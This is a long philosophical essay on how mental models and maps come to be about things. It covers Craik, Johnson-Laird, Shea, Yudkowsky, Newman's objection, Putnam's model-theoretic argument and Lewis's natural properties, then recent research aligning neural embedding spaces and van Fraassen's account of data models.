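Craik tentatively described symbolism as the ability of processes to parallel one another. He noticed that such parallels are common in nature, such as the one between a pool emptying and a cat's electrified fur losing its charge, but nobody would say that the fur is about the pool. Craik's explanation was that inorganic nature has the material for symbolism but lacks the sense organs and nervous system to use it. He also warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct types of thing, but he didn't say what determines which one it represents.

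Johnson-Laird, who had defended procedural semantics in 1977, later developed Craik's idea into a theory of reasoning. In *Mental models and human reasoning* (2010), he argues that people reason by building a model of each possibility that a set of sentences allows and then looking at what holds in those models, rather than by applying formal rules to the sentences.

Suppose four sentences tell you how five objects are arranged. A is left of B, which is left of C, while D stands in front of A and E in front of C. How is D related to E? The description fits this layout:

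```
A  B  C
D     E
```

You can see that D is to the left of E, though none of the sentences states this. Someone using formal rules would first have to infer that A is to the left of C. That step would be unnecessary if E were in front of B instead, so the problem should be easier if people reason by formal rules. Experiments found no reliable difference in difficulty between the two versions. But problems become much harder when a description fits two different layouts.

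Other experiments varied the number of possibilities. Participants heard that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, but not both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, but not both. These statements leave two possibilities. If each "or" allows both, five possibilities remain. Princeton students answered about 75% of the problems with two possibilities correctly, but less than 30% of those with five. Among the general public, the figures were just over 20% and less than 5%.

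These results are good evidence that people reason with models, but they bear less directly on reference. Participants can work out how D is related to E even though the letters stand for nothing in particular. Johnson-Laird's argument about reference is that theories relating words only to other words can't explain how a warning about a table helps a listener avoid it. On his theory, the listener builds a model like the one she would have built by seeing the table, and uses it to guide her movements.

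### Fowler's objections

Johnson-Laird calls his models iconic, meaning that their structure corresponds to the structure of what they represent. He takes the term from Peirce. Fowler (2015) asks in the doctoral thesis *Mental models and meaning* whether Johnson-Laird can use this part of Peirce's theory without the rest.

Fowler thinks the move does answer Searle. He imagines a Chinese room whose rule book tells Searle how to turn Chinese writing into pictures of the situations it describes, alter the pictures, and turn the results back into Chinese. Searle would then understand the stories, but only because he already knows what a restaurant looks like. Fowler therefore imagines someone born inside a robot, who learns to make pictures from its camera's signals and to match Chinese characters with them. This is more convincing, but it gives up the idea that structure is enough, since the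 camera connects the characters with the world.

Fowler's main objection concerns the interpretant, which Peirce thinks every sign must have. If a mental model's interpretant has to be a mind, the model needs an inner reader, and the regress returns. If the interpretant can be another sign, Johnson-Laird is explaining one symbol by another, which is what he accuses his opponents of doing. This is a good reason not to adopt all of Peirce's theory. Johnson-Laird could leave out the interpretant and say, as Craik did, that the model guides the body's movements.

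The objection about negation is harder to avoid. According to *What are mental models?*, a summary by proponents of the theory, models correspond to the structure of the world but also contain symbols for negation, probability and believability. An empty room has no part that corresponds to the "no" in "there is no car in this room". Fowler concludes that Johnson-Laird has brought back the unconnected symbols he wanted to eliminate. Johnson-Laird could explain the negation symbol by what a reasoner does with it, such as ruling out a possibility. But that use would be a procedure, much like those in his 1977 theory, so resemblance would explain only part of what people mean.

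Fowler also uses Fodor's argument that a picture has no privileged parts from which a compositional semantics could build its meaning, because however you cut up a picture of a person, each piece pictures part of the person. This is a fair point about photographs, but the layout of five letters does have privileged parts, and so does a map, where half of the dot for town B doesn't stand for half of the town.

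Fowler concludes that Johnson-Laird's account of meaning fails because it is inconsistent. His arguments show that Johnson-Laird can't keep everything he took from Peirce, but they do not refute the idea that minds represent by sharing structure with the world.

### Structure that a system uses

Structural correspondences are too easy to find. Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, shows this with the three alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are higher than snakes. We can define a relation that holds only between the eagle call and the leopard call, the leopard call and the snake call, and the eagle call and the snake call. This relation corresponds exactly to "higher than". But the monkeys never compare one call with another, so they learn nothing about height from the calls. We could define such a relation for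 any three calls and any ranking of three animals.

The American philosopher Robert Cummins accepted that structure determines content. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he distinguished what a representation represents from its target, which is what the system is using it to represent on a particular occasion. Suppose a visitor to Boston tries to find her way with a map of Chicago. The map represents Chicago accurately, and the error is in applying it to Boston. This explains misrepresentation, but something other than structure has to make Boston the target. A map also shares its structure with many things, so on this view it has many contents.

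Shea's solution is to count only the structure that a system exploits. He requires that the system's inner processes respond systematically to the relation between the vehicles, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to what the system does. The correspondence must also help explain how the system succeeds at tasks that natural selection or learning has shaped it to perform.

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that contains place cells. Each place cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, such as the top right corner of a box. On their own, these cells would be only a set of detectors, but cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another. When the rat is at rest, its place cells fire in sequences that match routes, including routes it is about to take to food. Shea supposes, simplifying the research, that the rat compares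 several sequences and follows the shortest. This gets it to the food by a short route because cells that activate one another stand for places that are close together.

Place cells are not arranged in the brain as the places they represent are arranged in the box. The relation between the cells that matters is the one that affects what the rat does. Shea's reply to critics in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2022) uses the same example to explain why a cell that only fires faster for larger quantities is not yet a structural representation. In a structural representation, the relation between two or more representations must itself carry content, as the connection between two place cells does when it represents nearness.

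This account handles error well. If an experimenter blocked a passage while the rat slept, the rat might plan a route through the barrier, and the mistake in its map would explain why it failed. The account also picks out nearness from the many other relations that correspond to the links between the cells, because nearness explains why the rat's routes are short. But this relies on a judgment about what best explains a success, so Putnam's point about human interests is as much a problem for it as for Millikan's account of the frog.

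Artiga doubts that exploiting structure is as special as its defenders think. Some crickets escape from bats with the help of cells that respond to ultrasound. Suppose one of these cells has two states, on and off, and fires much faster when it is on. Ultrasound has a far higher frequency than the ordinary noise around the cricket, so "fires faster than" corresponds to "has a higher frequency than", and the cricket survives because the states match the sounds. This simple detector is therefore a structural representation on a weak definition, although defenders of the idea wanted to exclude detectors.

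A stricter definition excludes the cricket by requiring that the system use the relations between items, not only the items themselves. Someone who travels from Paris to Berlin with a map of Europe relies on the distances and connections between the dots, while the cricket does not use the relation between on and off. Artiga accepts this difference but suspects that each time philosophers add a condition to exclude simple cases, the condition explains more than the structure does. That seems partly right in Shea's case, since the structure of the rat's map counts only because of what the rat gains by using it.

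### Yudkowsky's map and territory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong, has based a theory of knowledge on a comparison between beliefs and maps. Following Tarski, he takes a belief to be true when it corresponds to the world. He illustrates the difference between a belief and what it is about with a test for young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. Asked where Sally will look for it, children under about four say the box, while older children say the basket because they keep track of where Sally thinks the marble is as well as where it is.

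According to Yudkowsky, beliefs that match the world do so because some causal process made them match. For example, light bounces off a woman's untied shoelaces into her eyes, her eyes turn it into nerve signals, and her brain revises its picture of the shoes, even if she expected the laces to be tied.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Causal Reference*, uses causes to explain what beliefs are about as well as why they are accurate. Tarski's definition leaves this out, as Field had complained. Imagine a woman who goes outside at various times and finds it either bright and warm or dark and cool. To explain the pattern, she supposes that there is something, which she calls Sun, with two states. State 1 makes things bright and warm, and state 0 makes them dark and cool. Yudkowsky asks why "Sun" refers to the sun and not to an anteater in Venezuela. He finds the answer in two steps:

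1. The woman thinks of Sun as the cause of the brightness and warmth. If we trace the real causes of her sensations, we arrive at the sun.
2. To find out which real state goes with state 1, we compare probabilities. If the sun's being visible has a 95% chance of making things look bright to her, it goes with state 1, because that is the state she expects to make things bright.

He contrasts this with a case in which there is nothing to trace. Suppose our universe is a computer simulation, and its programmer has added two variables that record Yudkowsky's sneezes in opposite ways and affect nothing else. If he wondered whether some variable changes to 1 when he sneezes, nothing would make his thought about one variable rather than the other, even though the question might feel meaningful to him.

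On this theory, reference depends on the structure of the model as well as on causes, because we have to match the causes the woman imagines with the real ones. The theory still has trouble with determinacy, because her sensations are caused by the sun, the sunlight, the clear sky and the light entering her eyes, all of which are correlated with brightness. Yudkowsky himself says that state 1 corresponds to the sun being visible, "or rather, the Earth's rotational position". Error is easier to deal with. A floodlight and a heater could make the woman think that the sun is out, but Yudkowsky explained in the comments that reference depends on a repeated type of causal link, so one night of floodlighting would not change what "Sun" refers to.

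Yudkowsky wrote that he had not come across any philosophical theory in which reference requires causal links. A commenter replied that the causal theory of reference implies nearly everything in *Causal Reference* except its use of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's methods for analysing causes. The commenter is largely right, but Kripke's causal chains run from speaker to speaker. Yudkowsky's run from things through the senses into one person's model, which is closer to Dretske's view.

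Yudkowsky's account goes further than Dretske's on things that can no longer affect anyone. Suppose a spaceship crosses the cosmological horizon, so that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal it then sends from ever reaching us. Some philosophers have held that a statement has meaning only if its truth would make a difference to what somebody could experience, which would make it meaningless to say that the ship still exists. Yudkowsky thinks the statement is meaningful and true. People who saw the ship can trace their experience back to its construction, and they have learned from many observations that matter doesn't vanish without trace. They can therefore follow the causes forward to the ship beyond the horizon. The question could matter in practice, because nobody would send colonists that far if they expected the ship to stop existing.

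So we can refer to a thing that doesn't affect us, as long as we can reach it through causes that do. This would also cover Putnam's secretive superbillionaires. However, reference then depends partly on a description, since we pick out the ship as whatever became of the thing we saw being built. Similarly, Le Verrier picked out Neptune by its effects on orbits that astronomers could observe. The theory also covers only things that have causes or effects. Numbers have neither, so Yudkowsky gives a separate account of arithmetic, in which statements are about structures that axioms describe.

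### A mathematics of map-making

John Wentworth, another contributor to LessWrong, accepts that people should judge a belief by the process that produced it. In one of his examples, taken from Yudkowsky, two people each own a box, and one of the boxes contains a diamond. They bid to hire a clever arguer, who will then collect every sign that the diamond is in the winner's box. However good the arguments are, they provide no evidence for the conclusion, because the diamond's location had no influence on which conclusion the arguer was hired to defend.

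In *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, Wentworth points out that nobody has a mathematical theory of the processes that produce accurate maps. Such a theory could draw on a good existing theory of causation, and on information theory, which can measure how much a map tells us about a territory. But when Google makes a street map of New York from photographs, nearly all the information in the photographs is lost, including the colours of the cars and the faces of the pedestrians, and yet the map can be accurate. Wentworth wants a theory that explains what "accurate" means here and what a process has to do to produce such maps. The same question arises for beliefs, since people have beliefs about trees and chairs, not about every atom in them.

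One commenter suggested using homomorphisms, which are mappings that preserve structure but can merge several items into one. A homomorphism from a city to its street map would send thousands of spots in a junction to one point, and a line would join two points only if a street joined the junctions. This describes precisely how the map loses detail but keeps the connections.

It doesn't specify which connections the map should keep. Another commenter said that a driver cares about the streets, while an advertising executive might care more about the billboards. A map of the billboards could preserve its chosen relations perfectly and contain as much information as the street map, but it would be useless for driving. Wentworth agreed that the purpose of the summary and the accuracy of its predictions are "basically the whole story", and said he wanted one theory to cover both. Shea bases purpose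 on what the system has learned or evolved to do. Wentworth's post states the mathematical problem but doesn't solve it.

### Is this Quine's philosophy?

In 2011, before Yudkowsky published his account of reference, members of LessWrong discussed how original his philosophy was. In *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, Muehlhauser (2011) argued that the site's main positions had been standard for half a century in a movement called Quinean naturalism. W. V. Quine held that philosophy is continuous with science, and that the study of knowledge should become part of psychology and ask how people get from sensory stimulation to a picture of the world. Muehlhauser saw the same approach in Yudkowsky, who also uses the mind's current methods to find and correct its faults.

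Yudkowsky rejected the description. He granted that philosophers can be useful and that it sometimes helps to speak their language, but denied that Less Wrong was a branch of "the mighty tree of mainstream philosophy". He said that he had worked out his positions, which were mostly about ethics, because he needed them for his work on AI, and only afterwards looked for the nearest philosophical equivalents. He added that the philosophers' versions were never quite right for his purposes. When Muehlhauser suggested that his theory of truth was Peirce's, he answered that it was "explicitly Tarskian", though he acknowledged Peirce's influence on another point. On language, he acknowledged the influence of Alfred Korzybski, the Polish-American writer who coined the phrase "the map is not the territory".

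Muehlhauser accepted this account of where the ideas came from and said their disagreement was resolved, but he still thought the two philosophies shared many basic assumptions. Both men could be right, since people can reach similar views independently. Other participants thought Yudkowsky's views were closer to those of Carnap and the logical empiricists. He shares their respect for observation but disagrees with them about statements that nobody could ever test.

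Yudkowsky's view of reference only weakly resembles Quine's. Quine held that our beliefs face experience together, not one at a time, and that different ways of assigning referents to a person's words can fit everything she says and does equally well. Yudkowsky thinks we could in principle compare map and territory point by point, by tracing the causes of our experiences. Some philosophers object that nobody can step outside her own beliefs to make the comparison. Quine's point about reference would apply even to someone who could, because she might find more than one way to match map to territory.

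## Does a model's structure settle what it is about?

The map with dots a, b and c fits any three places the same distances apart as the three towns. It doesn't fit places with different spacing only because we decided that centimetres on the paper stand for kilometres on the ground. If the gaps between the dots could stand for any relation among the places, the map would fit any three things. Max Newman made this point about structure in general in 1928, and anyone who explains reference by structure has had to answer it since.

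### Newman's objection to Russell

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, was responding to *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), in which Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of things that nobody perceives. For example, Russell thought we can't know what the physical causes of musical notes are like in themselves. But notes of different pitches must have different causes, so we may assume that the causes form a series, as the notes do. Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from somebody's description.

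Newman used "sameness of structure" to mean the kind of correspondence that holds between the towns and the dots. His own example was a drawing that shows a group of people as dots, with a line joining any two who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though a line of ink is nothing like an acquaintance.

Newman objected that if all we know about some part of the world is that *some* relation gives it a certain structure, then what we know is true of any collection with the right number of members. Logicians treat a two-place relation as a list of the ordered pairs it holds between. Three things make nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and each pair can be on the list or off it, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Six of these put the three things in a strict order. So some relation arranges three towns as first, second and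 third, and some relation does the same for the Eiffel Tower, the number seven and Napoleon. If you know only that a relation of this kind holds among the contents of a box, you know only that the box contains three things.

The same trick works on maps. We can pair the three dots with three teaspoons in any way we like, and define a relation that holds between two teaspoons exactly when their dots are less than 4.5 cm apart. The dots and the teaspoons then correspond by definition, and the map is as good a map of the teaspoons as it was of the towns. *Is Structure Not Enough?* points out that this is a problem for Russell, because knowledge of the external world ought to depend on observation, but on his view observation can discover only how many things there are.

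Newman considered that Russell might call a relation we invent by listing pairs "fictitious" and say he meant only "real" ones. Newman replied with four objects called a, α, β and γ, and a relation that links a to each of the others. This relation looks fictitious, but "has a name from a different alphabet" links the same objects, and that is a real relation, though a trivial one. Anyone who describes a structure has to label its parts, so trivial relations of this kind are always available. Russell would then have to say that the structure of the world comes from an "important" relation. But Newman argued that we can't compare the importance of two relations if all we know about them is which things they link. He concluded that Russell had to allow us direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in space and time.

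Most readers take Russell's reply, a letter of 24 April 1928, as a concession. *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* (Landini 2017) argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the letter. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* develops another defence, which takes relations "in intension", so that being taller is a condition people can meet rather than a list of pairs. Two relations can then differ even if they hold between the same things. This blocks the trick, but anyone who knows which condition a relation is knows more than its structure.

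### Ann, Bob and Cat

In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam used a similar argument against the view that even an ideal theory, one that passed every test people could ever make, might be false. He argued that some way of pairing the theory's words with things in the world will always make it true, and asked what could make that pairing the wrong one.

The simplest version of his argument only shuffles what words refer to. Suppose Ann is taller than Bob, and Bob is taller than Cat. On the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its owner, and "taller" applies to three pairs: Ann and Bob, Ann and Cat, and Bob and Cat. Now suppose "Ann" refers to Bob, "Bob" to Cat, and "Cat" to Ann. Shifting the pairs for "taller" in the same way gives Bob and Cat, Bob and Ann, and Cat and Ann.

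| Sentence | Ordinary pair | Does "taller" apply? | Shifted pair | Does shifted "taller" apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Bob | Ann, Bob | yes | Bob, Cat | yes |
| Ann is taller than Cat | Ann, Cat | yes | Bob, Ann | yes |
| Bob is taller than Cat | Bob, Cat | yes | Cat, Ann | yes |
| Bob is taller than Ann | Bob, Ann | no | Cat, Bob | no |
| Cat is taller than Ann | Cat, Ann | no | Ann, Bob | no |
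| Cat is taller than Bob | Cat, Bob | no | Ann, Cat | no |

Every sentence keeps its truth value. This includes longer sentences, because "not" and "and" depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "everyone" and "someone" still cover the same three people. Nobody could detect the shift by finding out which sentences English speakers accept.

Asking what would have been true if people's heights had been different doesn't help either, because we can state the shifted relation as a rule. One person is "taller" than another, in the shifted sense, if the person before her in the circle Ann, Bob, Cat is really taller than the person before the other. If Bob outgrew Ann, "Ann is taller than Bob" would become false on both interpretations at the same moment. In Putnam's own example, described in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*, the shuffle makes the word "cat" apply to cherries.

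Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam always begins by distinguishing two kinds of constraint on reference. Theoretical constraints are sentences whose truth values we hold fixed, and Azzouni thinks they can do little by themselves to determine reference. Operational constraints tie sentences to tests and observations, but they may not do much better. If a tape measure leads us to accept "Ann is taller than Bob", the measurement supports the sentence as a whole, which is true on both interpretations in the example.

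According to PhilPapers, Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might mean cherry, and he blamed his opponents' picture of a world independent of our ways of finding out about it. Many people who reject his conclusion still have to explain what prevents "cat" from meaning cherry.

### Resemblance is cheap

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued against the idea that pictures represent things by resembling them. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he pointed out that resemblance runs in both directions, while representation doesn't. A portrait of the Duke of Wellington and the Duke resemble each other, but the Duke doesn't represent the portrait. Cars from one assembly line resemble one another far more closely than any painting resembles a duke, yet none of them is a picture of the others. Structural correspondence also runs in both directions, as Demski said of matching in general, so if it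 were enough for reference, the towns would be about the map.

Goodman also argued, in an essay on similarity, that resemblance is too easy to find. If belonging to any class counts as a property, then in a world that contains only Ann, Bob and Cat, Ann and Bob share two properties: belonging to the class of Ann and Bob, and belonging to the class of all three. Bob and Cat also share two, and so do Ann and Cat, so every pair is equally alike. To avoid this result, we have to say that some properties matter more than others, as Russell had to say about relations.

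### "Just more theory"

The obvious objection to the shuffle is that "Ann" can't refer to Bob, because Ann's parents gave the name to Ann and other people got it from them. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". The objection adds sentences to an account of the world, such as "Ann is the person her parents named 'Ann'", and we can shuffle what the words in those sentences refer to as well. "Ann" then refers to Bob, and "named" applies to whichever pairs keep the new sentence true.

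In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis replied that the causal theorist requires an interpretation to fit the causal facts themselves. She is not just adding another sentence for an interpretation to make true. Reinterpreting every word in a nutritionist's account of why bread is good for people does not stop bread from nourishing them. Lewis also recalled a joke about a philosopher who says that his critic has misinterpreted him, "For I intended that there be no counterexamples," to mock the idea that only our wish to be right fixes what our words refer to.

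Lewis is right about this, because the causal theory doesn't require anyone to believe it for reference to work. A stranger who overhears the name "Feynman" in a market and uses it refers to Feynman, whether or not she has heard of causal chains. Putnam can still ask why causation should fix reference, rather than some shifted relation that links the name "Ann" to Bob. A causal theorist can reply that this is a discovery about reference, just as it was a discovery that genes, rather than some gerrymandered substitute, explain inheritance. But that reply needs the support of a theory that explains cases, and existing causal theories have trouble with the name "Madagascar" and with the woman who names the water in a glass.

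*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection applies to every causal theory of perception, not just Russell's. But Newman was asking what we can know about unperceived things. A thought can be about Ann because of a causal connection to her, even if the thinker doesn't know about that connection, so a theory of reference is less vulnerable to his objection than a theory of knowledge.

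### Natural properties

Lewis thought causes were only part of the answer, and proposed that some properties are more *natural* than others. Things that share a natural property, such as mass or electric charge, are alike in some respect. Other properties, such as being either a teaspoon or a Tuesday, group things that need not be alike. Lewis held that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that best combines fitting what speakers say and do with giving their words natural properties to refer to. "Taller" therefore means taller, because the shifted relation has to be defined by way of the circle of people and is less natural.

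Lewis's natural properties supply the distinction between important and trivial relations that Newman thought Russell could not draw. Newman found it absurd to count importance among the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world, but Lewis was willing to say something close to that about naturalness. He argued that we need natural properties anyway, to explain what makes things similar and which regularities are laws of nature. If he is right, we can also use them to explain reference without assuming anything extra about the world.

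But naturalness doesn't rule out every rival interpretation. Let "Ann" refer to Cat, "Cat" to Ann and "Bob" to Bob, and let "taller" mean *shorter*. "Ann is taller than Bob" now means that Cat is shorter than Bob, which is true. "Cat is taller than Ann" means that Ann is shorter than Cat, which is false, as before. Every sentence in the table keeps its truth value, and being shorter is as natural as being taller. A larger vocabulary would help, because the swap might turn a true sentence about Ann's job or Cat's hair into a false one. Otherwise we need to appeal again to Ann herself, and to the fact that people learned "Ann" from others who were talking about her.

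Raatikainen reports that most philosophers have found Putnam's argument unconvincing. They generally agree that something fixes reference, such as causes or naturalness, but disagree about what. The argument is a bigger problem for the view that a model's structure alone fixes reference, because all these replies add something to the structure.

### Use

Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a list of which of his assistants is taller than which, and uses it to decide whom to send for tins on the top shelf. The list puts Ann first, so he calls her, and she reaches the tins. Her height explains why this works. The shifted interpretation, on which Ann's entry is about Bob, can't explain it without going back round the circle to Ann. The interpretation that swaps taller and shorter also fails, because it makes Cat the shopkeeper's first choice, and Cat isn't the person who comes when he calls. Putnam could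 also reinterpret "calls" and "reaches", but that wouldn't change whether the tins come down from the shelf.

Shea would give this answer, and a teleosemanticist would give a similar one. It rules out interpretations involving cherries and circles, but not every rival interpretation. A long reach helps an assistant get tins off a shelf, as height does, so the list might rank the assistants by reach. This is the frog problem again, which is much smaller than Putnam's.

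### Do rival matchings turn up in practice?

Newman and Putnam rely on relations that nobody would use for anything. If we fix the relation on each side in advance, we can count the good matchings that remain. The three towns had one when the distances between them differed and six when the distances were all equal. Since 2025, computer scientists have been trying to do the same with much larger structures that neural networks have learned from text and pictures.

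An embedding model is a network that turns a piece of text into a list of several hundred numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space. Texts with similar meanings get points in similar directions. Each model has its own axes, so two models' points for the same sentence have nothing obvious in common. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models grow, they become more similar in which things they place close together, even if one model was trained on text and another on pictures. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, it should be possible to align two models' spaces without knowing in advance which points correspond.

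Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million passages as one model represents them and a million different passages as another does, so that it never saw one passage in both forms. It learned a translation under three main conditions:

1. A second network, trained to spot fakes, should not be able to tell translated points from real ones.
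2. A point translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
3. The translation should preserve similarities between points.

To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues had it translate the point for a new passage, then ranked 8,192 candidate passages by how close their points were to the translated one. Random guessing would put the right passage first once in 8,192 tries, and at about rank 4,096 on average. Across the twenty directions of translation among five text models, vec2vec put the right passage first between 82% and 100% of the time, and the passage's average rank was never worse than about 5. When the researchers dropped the condition about similarities for one pair of models, the average rank worsened to 4,197, about what random guessing would give.

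Performance was worse on medical records, which were unlike the training passages. For some pairs of models, the right record came first in as few as 1% of cases, though even the worst average rank, 1,414, was much better than chance. The training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got equally good or better results with a much simpler method, which finds clusters in each space, matches them by how similar they are to one another, and then works out roughly how to rotate one space onto the other. So the spaces of these text models have much the same shape.

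Matching text with pictures is harder. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) used ten kinds of thing, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. For each kind, they took the average point an image model gave to pictures of it and the average point a language model gave to descriptions of it. They then looked for the pairing of the ten picture points with the ten text points that best preserved the distances between points. There are 3,628,800 pairings, and a random one gets one kind in ten right on average. Most of the models they tried did better. With the best image model, the pairing was 80% correct on one set of pictures and 100% on another set of the same ten kinds.

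These figures are impressive, but for larger problems Schnaus and colleagues chose the kinds whose distances agreed best in the two models. They could do this only because they already knew the right answers, and accuracy still dropped as they added more kinds. They expected trouble with concepts that hardly appear in pictures, such as freedom of speech, and with symmetrical arrangements, where several pairings are equally good. Some of the agreement also doesn't depend on a vision network, since even raw pixels matched the text better in the correct pairing than in a shuffled one. This is probably because pictures of similar things often have similar colours, as with animals, which tend to stand on grass.

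*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) improved the method by comparing the order of the similarities and ignoring their sizes. For example, both models need only put "cat" closer to "dog" than to "aeroplane". With 100 kinds of thing, where chance is 1%, it got 79% right, against 15% for the 2025 method with the same search procedure. That result used CLIP, an image model that had already had help from language because it learned from pictures with captions. In other comparisons with 100 kinds, *RankAlign* got roughly 30% to 60% right.

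Zhao and colleagues also proved that relabelling some items in the right pairing can produce a pairing that is as good only if the relabelling changes the structure by no more than twice the amount by which the two structures disagree. Three towns, each 40 km from the other two, are the extreme case, because relabelling them changes nothing. The more irregular a structure is, the fewer wrong pairings can be as good as the right one.

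Individual pictures and captions are harder to match than whole kinds. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, 2026) aligned image models with language models using pictures and captions that did not go together, then tested the alignment on pictures whose captions they knew. A score of 0 means the correct caption always ranked first, and 0.5 is chance. The average score over 21 pairs of models was 0.154, so the correct caption was on average about 15% of the way down the list. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 0.0006. Vec2vec was generally close to chance on this task.

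*Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026), from another group, tried three matching methods on captioned photographs without any known pairs, and all three found the right partner about as often as random guessing. It concluded that the image and text models were not similar enough to match on structure alone, and that a handful of known pairs was necessary. This conflicts with the result from Schnaus and Dagès's group less than it seems to, because that group started from a rough matching of clusters and used a score that gives credit for coming close, whereas the failed methods had to find the exact partner.

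*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found the same difference between coarse and fine structure. It measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in an image model were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The share was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 items and 0.8% in a collection of 15 million, which is still far above chance. Image and language models agree on which things are cars, but not on which cars are most alike. With 15 million items to choose from, the image model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds another car of the same make.

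Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, expect this gap to remain however large models become, because pictures and sentences carry different information. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches have almost identical captions, but an image model represents them quite differently. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), however, proves that two models will agree, up to a rotation, if their training data show the same world and pair up the same states of it. Both papers may be right, because real captions leave out much of what photographs show.

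The experiments are good evidence that two learned structures often have few good matchings to each other, at least when we compare broad categories. In practice, then, a rich structure doesn't fit every other structure of the same size equally well, as Putnam's argument can lead us to worry, provided we compare similarity with similarity. But the researchers chose which relation to compare in each space, and Newman's objection assumes that nobody has made that choice.

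The experiments also do not match either model to the world. Suppose we shuffle the referents of two text models in the same way, so that the point for "cat" in each stands for cherries. All the distances in both spaces would stay the same, and vec2vec would translate between them just as well. Successful translation therefore shows that the two models have similar structures, but not what their points stand for.

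Photographs are different, because light from actual cats produced them. If structure leads us from the word "cat" to a cluster of cat photographs, the word gains a link to cats, but the camera supplied that link and the structure only passed it on. There is a similar example in the work on text. Jha's group showed that someone who stole a database of embeddings could translate them into the space of a familiar model and recover information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails. This works because the thief can feed the familiar model sentences he already understands and see where it places them.

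## Can anyone check a model against the world?

Suppose we have settled that the dots a, b and c on a map stand for the towns A, B and C, and that each centimetre stands for 10 km. The map is then right or wrong about the distances. To check it, a traveller measures 3 cm between a and b, drives from A to B, sees that the odometer has gone up by 30 km, and concludes that the map is right. But the odometer reading is another representation, and so is her belief about it, so she has compared the map with other representations and not directly with the land.

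### The comparison objection

Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, states the general worry that if a true proposition is one that corresponds to the world, you can never know whether a proposition is true, because you can't get outside your head to see things as they are.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, idealists hold that reality is something like a collection of beliefs, so a belief can be true only by cohering with other beliefs. Bishop Berkeley's remark that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea" suggests a similar view. The encyclopedia's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* gives the usual answer that the likeness is structural. The truth that the cat is on the mat doesn't sound or smell like a cat, but its parts can be arranged as the cat and the mat are. Newman showed that structure settles little unless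 we know which relations to compare, but here we assume we do.

At most, the objection shows that nobody can tell whether a model matches the world. It doesn't show that truth is coherence. If a cartographer guesses that two towns are 30 km apart, and they are, her guess is correct even if nobody ever measures the distance.

The result of any check is another belief, but comparing two representations can still tell us about the land if the land affected one of them independently of the other. The check would be pointless if the traveller's belief about the odometer came from the map, but it came from the road, which turned the wheels. If the towns had been 40 km apart, the dial would have gone up by 40, whatever the map showed. The objector can still ask how the traveller knows that odometers work, and the traveller will have to answer with more beliefs.

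### Theories and models of data

*Representation*, by the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (2006), examines a version of this problem in physics. His view, constructive empiricism, is that a good theory has to fit what people can observe, and that we may stay agnostic about the rest.

Van Fraassen starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach raised in 1920. A physical theory defines a mathematical structure, and we want to say that this structure matches something in the world, such as a thunderstorm. A mathematical matching is a function between two sets, but a thunderstorm is not a set. We could use the set of the storm's parts, but we can divide a storm into parts in many ways, and whoever picks one way is already representing the storm. A realist such as Lewis would answer that some divisions are natural. Van Fraassen replies that "natural" gets its whole meaning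 here from its role in rescuing the realist's position.

He then uses the double-slit experiment to look at what physicists do. Light from a very weak source passes through two narrow slits and leaves one spot at a time on a screen.

1. The physicists divide the screen into small areas and record what proportion of the first n spots fell in each. They do this with both slits open, with only slit A open, and with only slit B open.
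2. A curve-smoothing program turns the three records into three probability functions, p, p_A and p_B. This step adds a hypothesis, because later spots might not fit the curves.
3. The physicists compare theories with these functions. One theory treats the light from two open slits as a mixture of the light from each, so that for some fixed weight w, p(x) = w·p_A(x) + (1 − w)·p_B(x) in every area x.

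The experiment refutes that theory. If p_A and p_B are both 0.02 in some area, every mixture of them is also 0.02 there, but some such areas stay almost dark when both slits are open. A different theory, which derives all three functions from a geometrical model of probability, fits the results.

In the last step, the physicists compare one mathematical object with another. Van Fraassen calls the three functions a data model, and this model is as abstract as the theory. *The Scope of the Construction of Experience in Empiricist Structuralism* (Gentile, 2017) discusses the resulting "Loss of Reality Objection", which holds that if science could refer only to mathematical models, reality would play no role in it.

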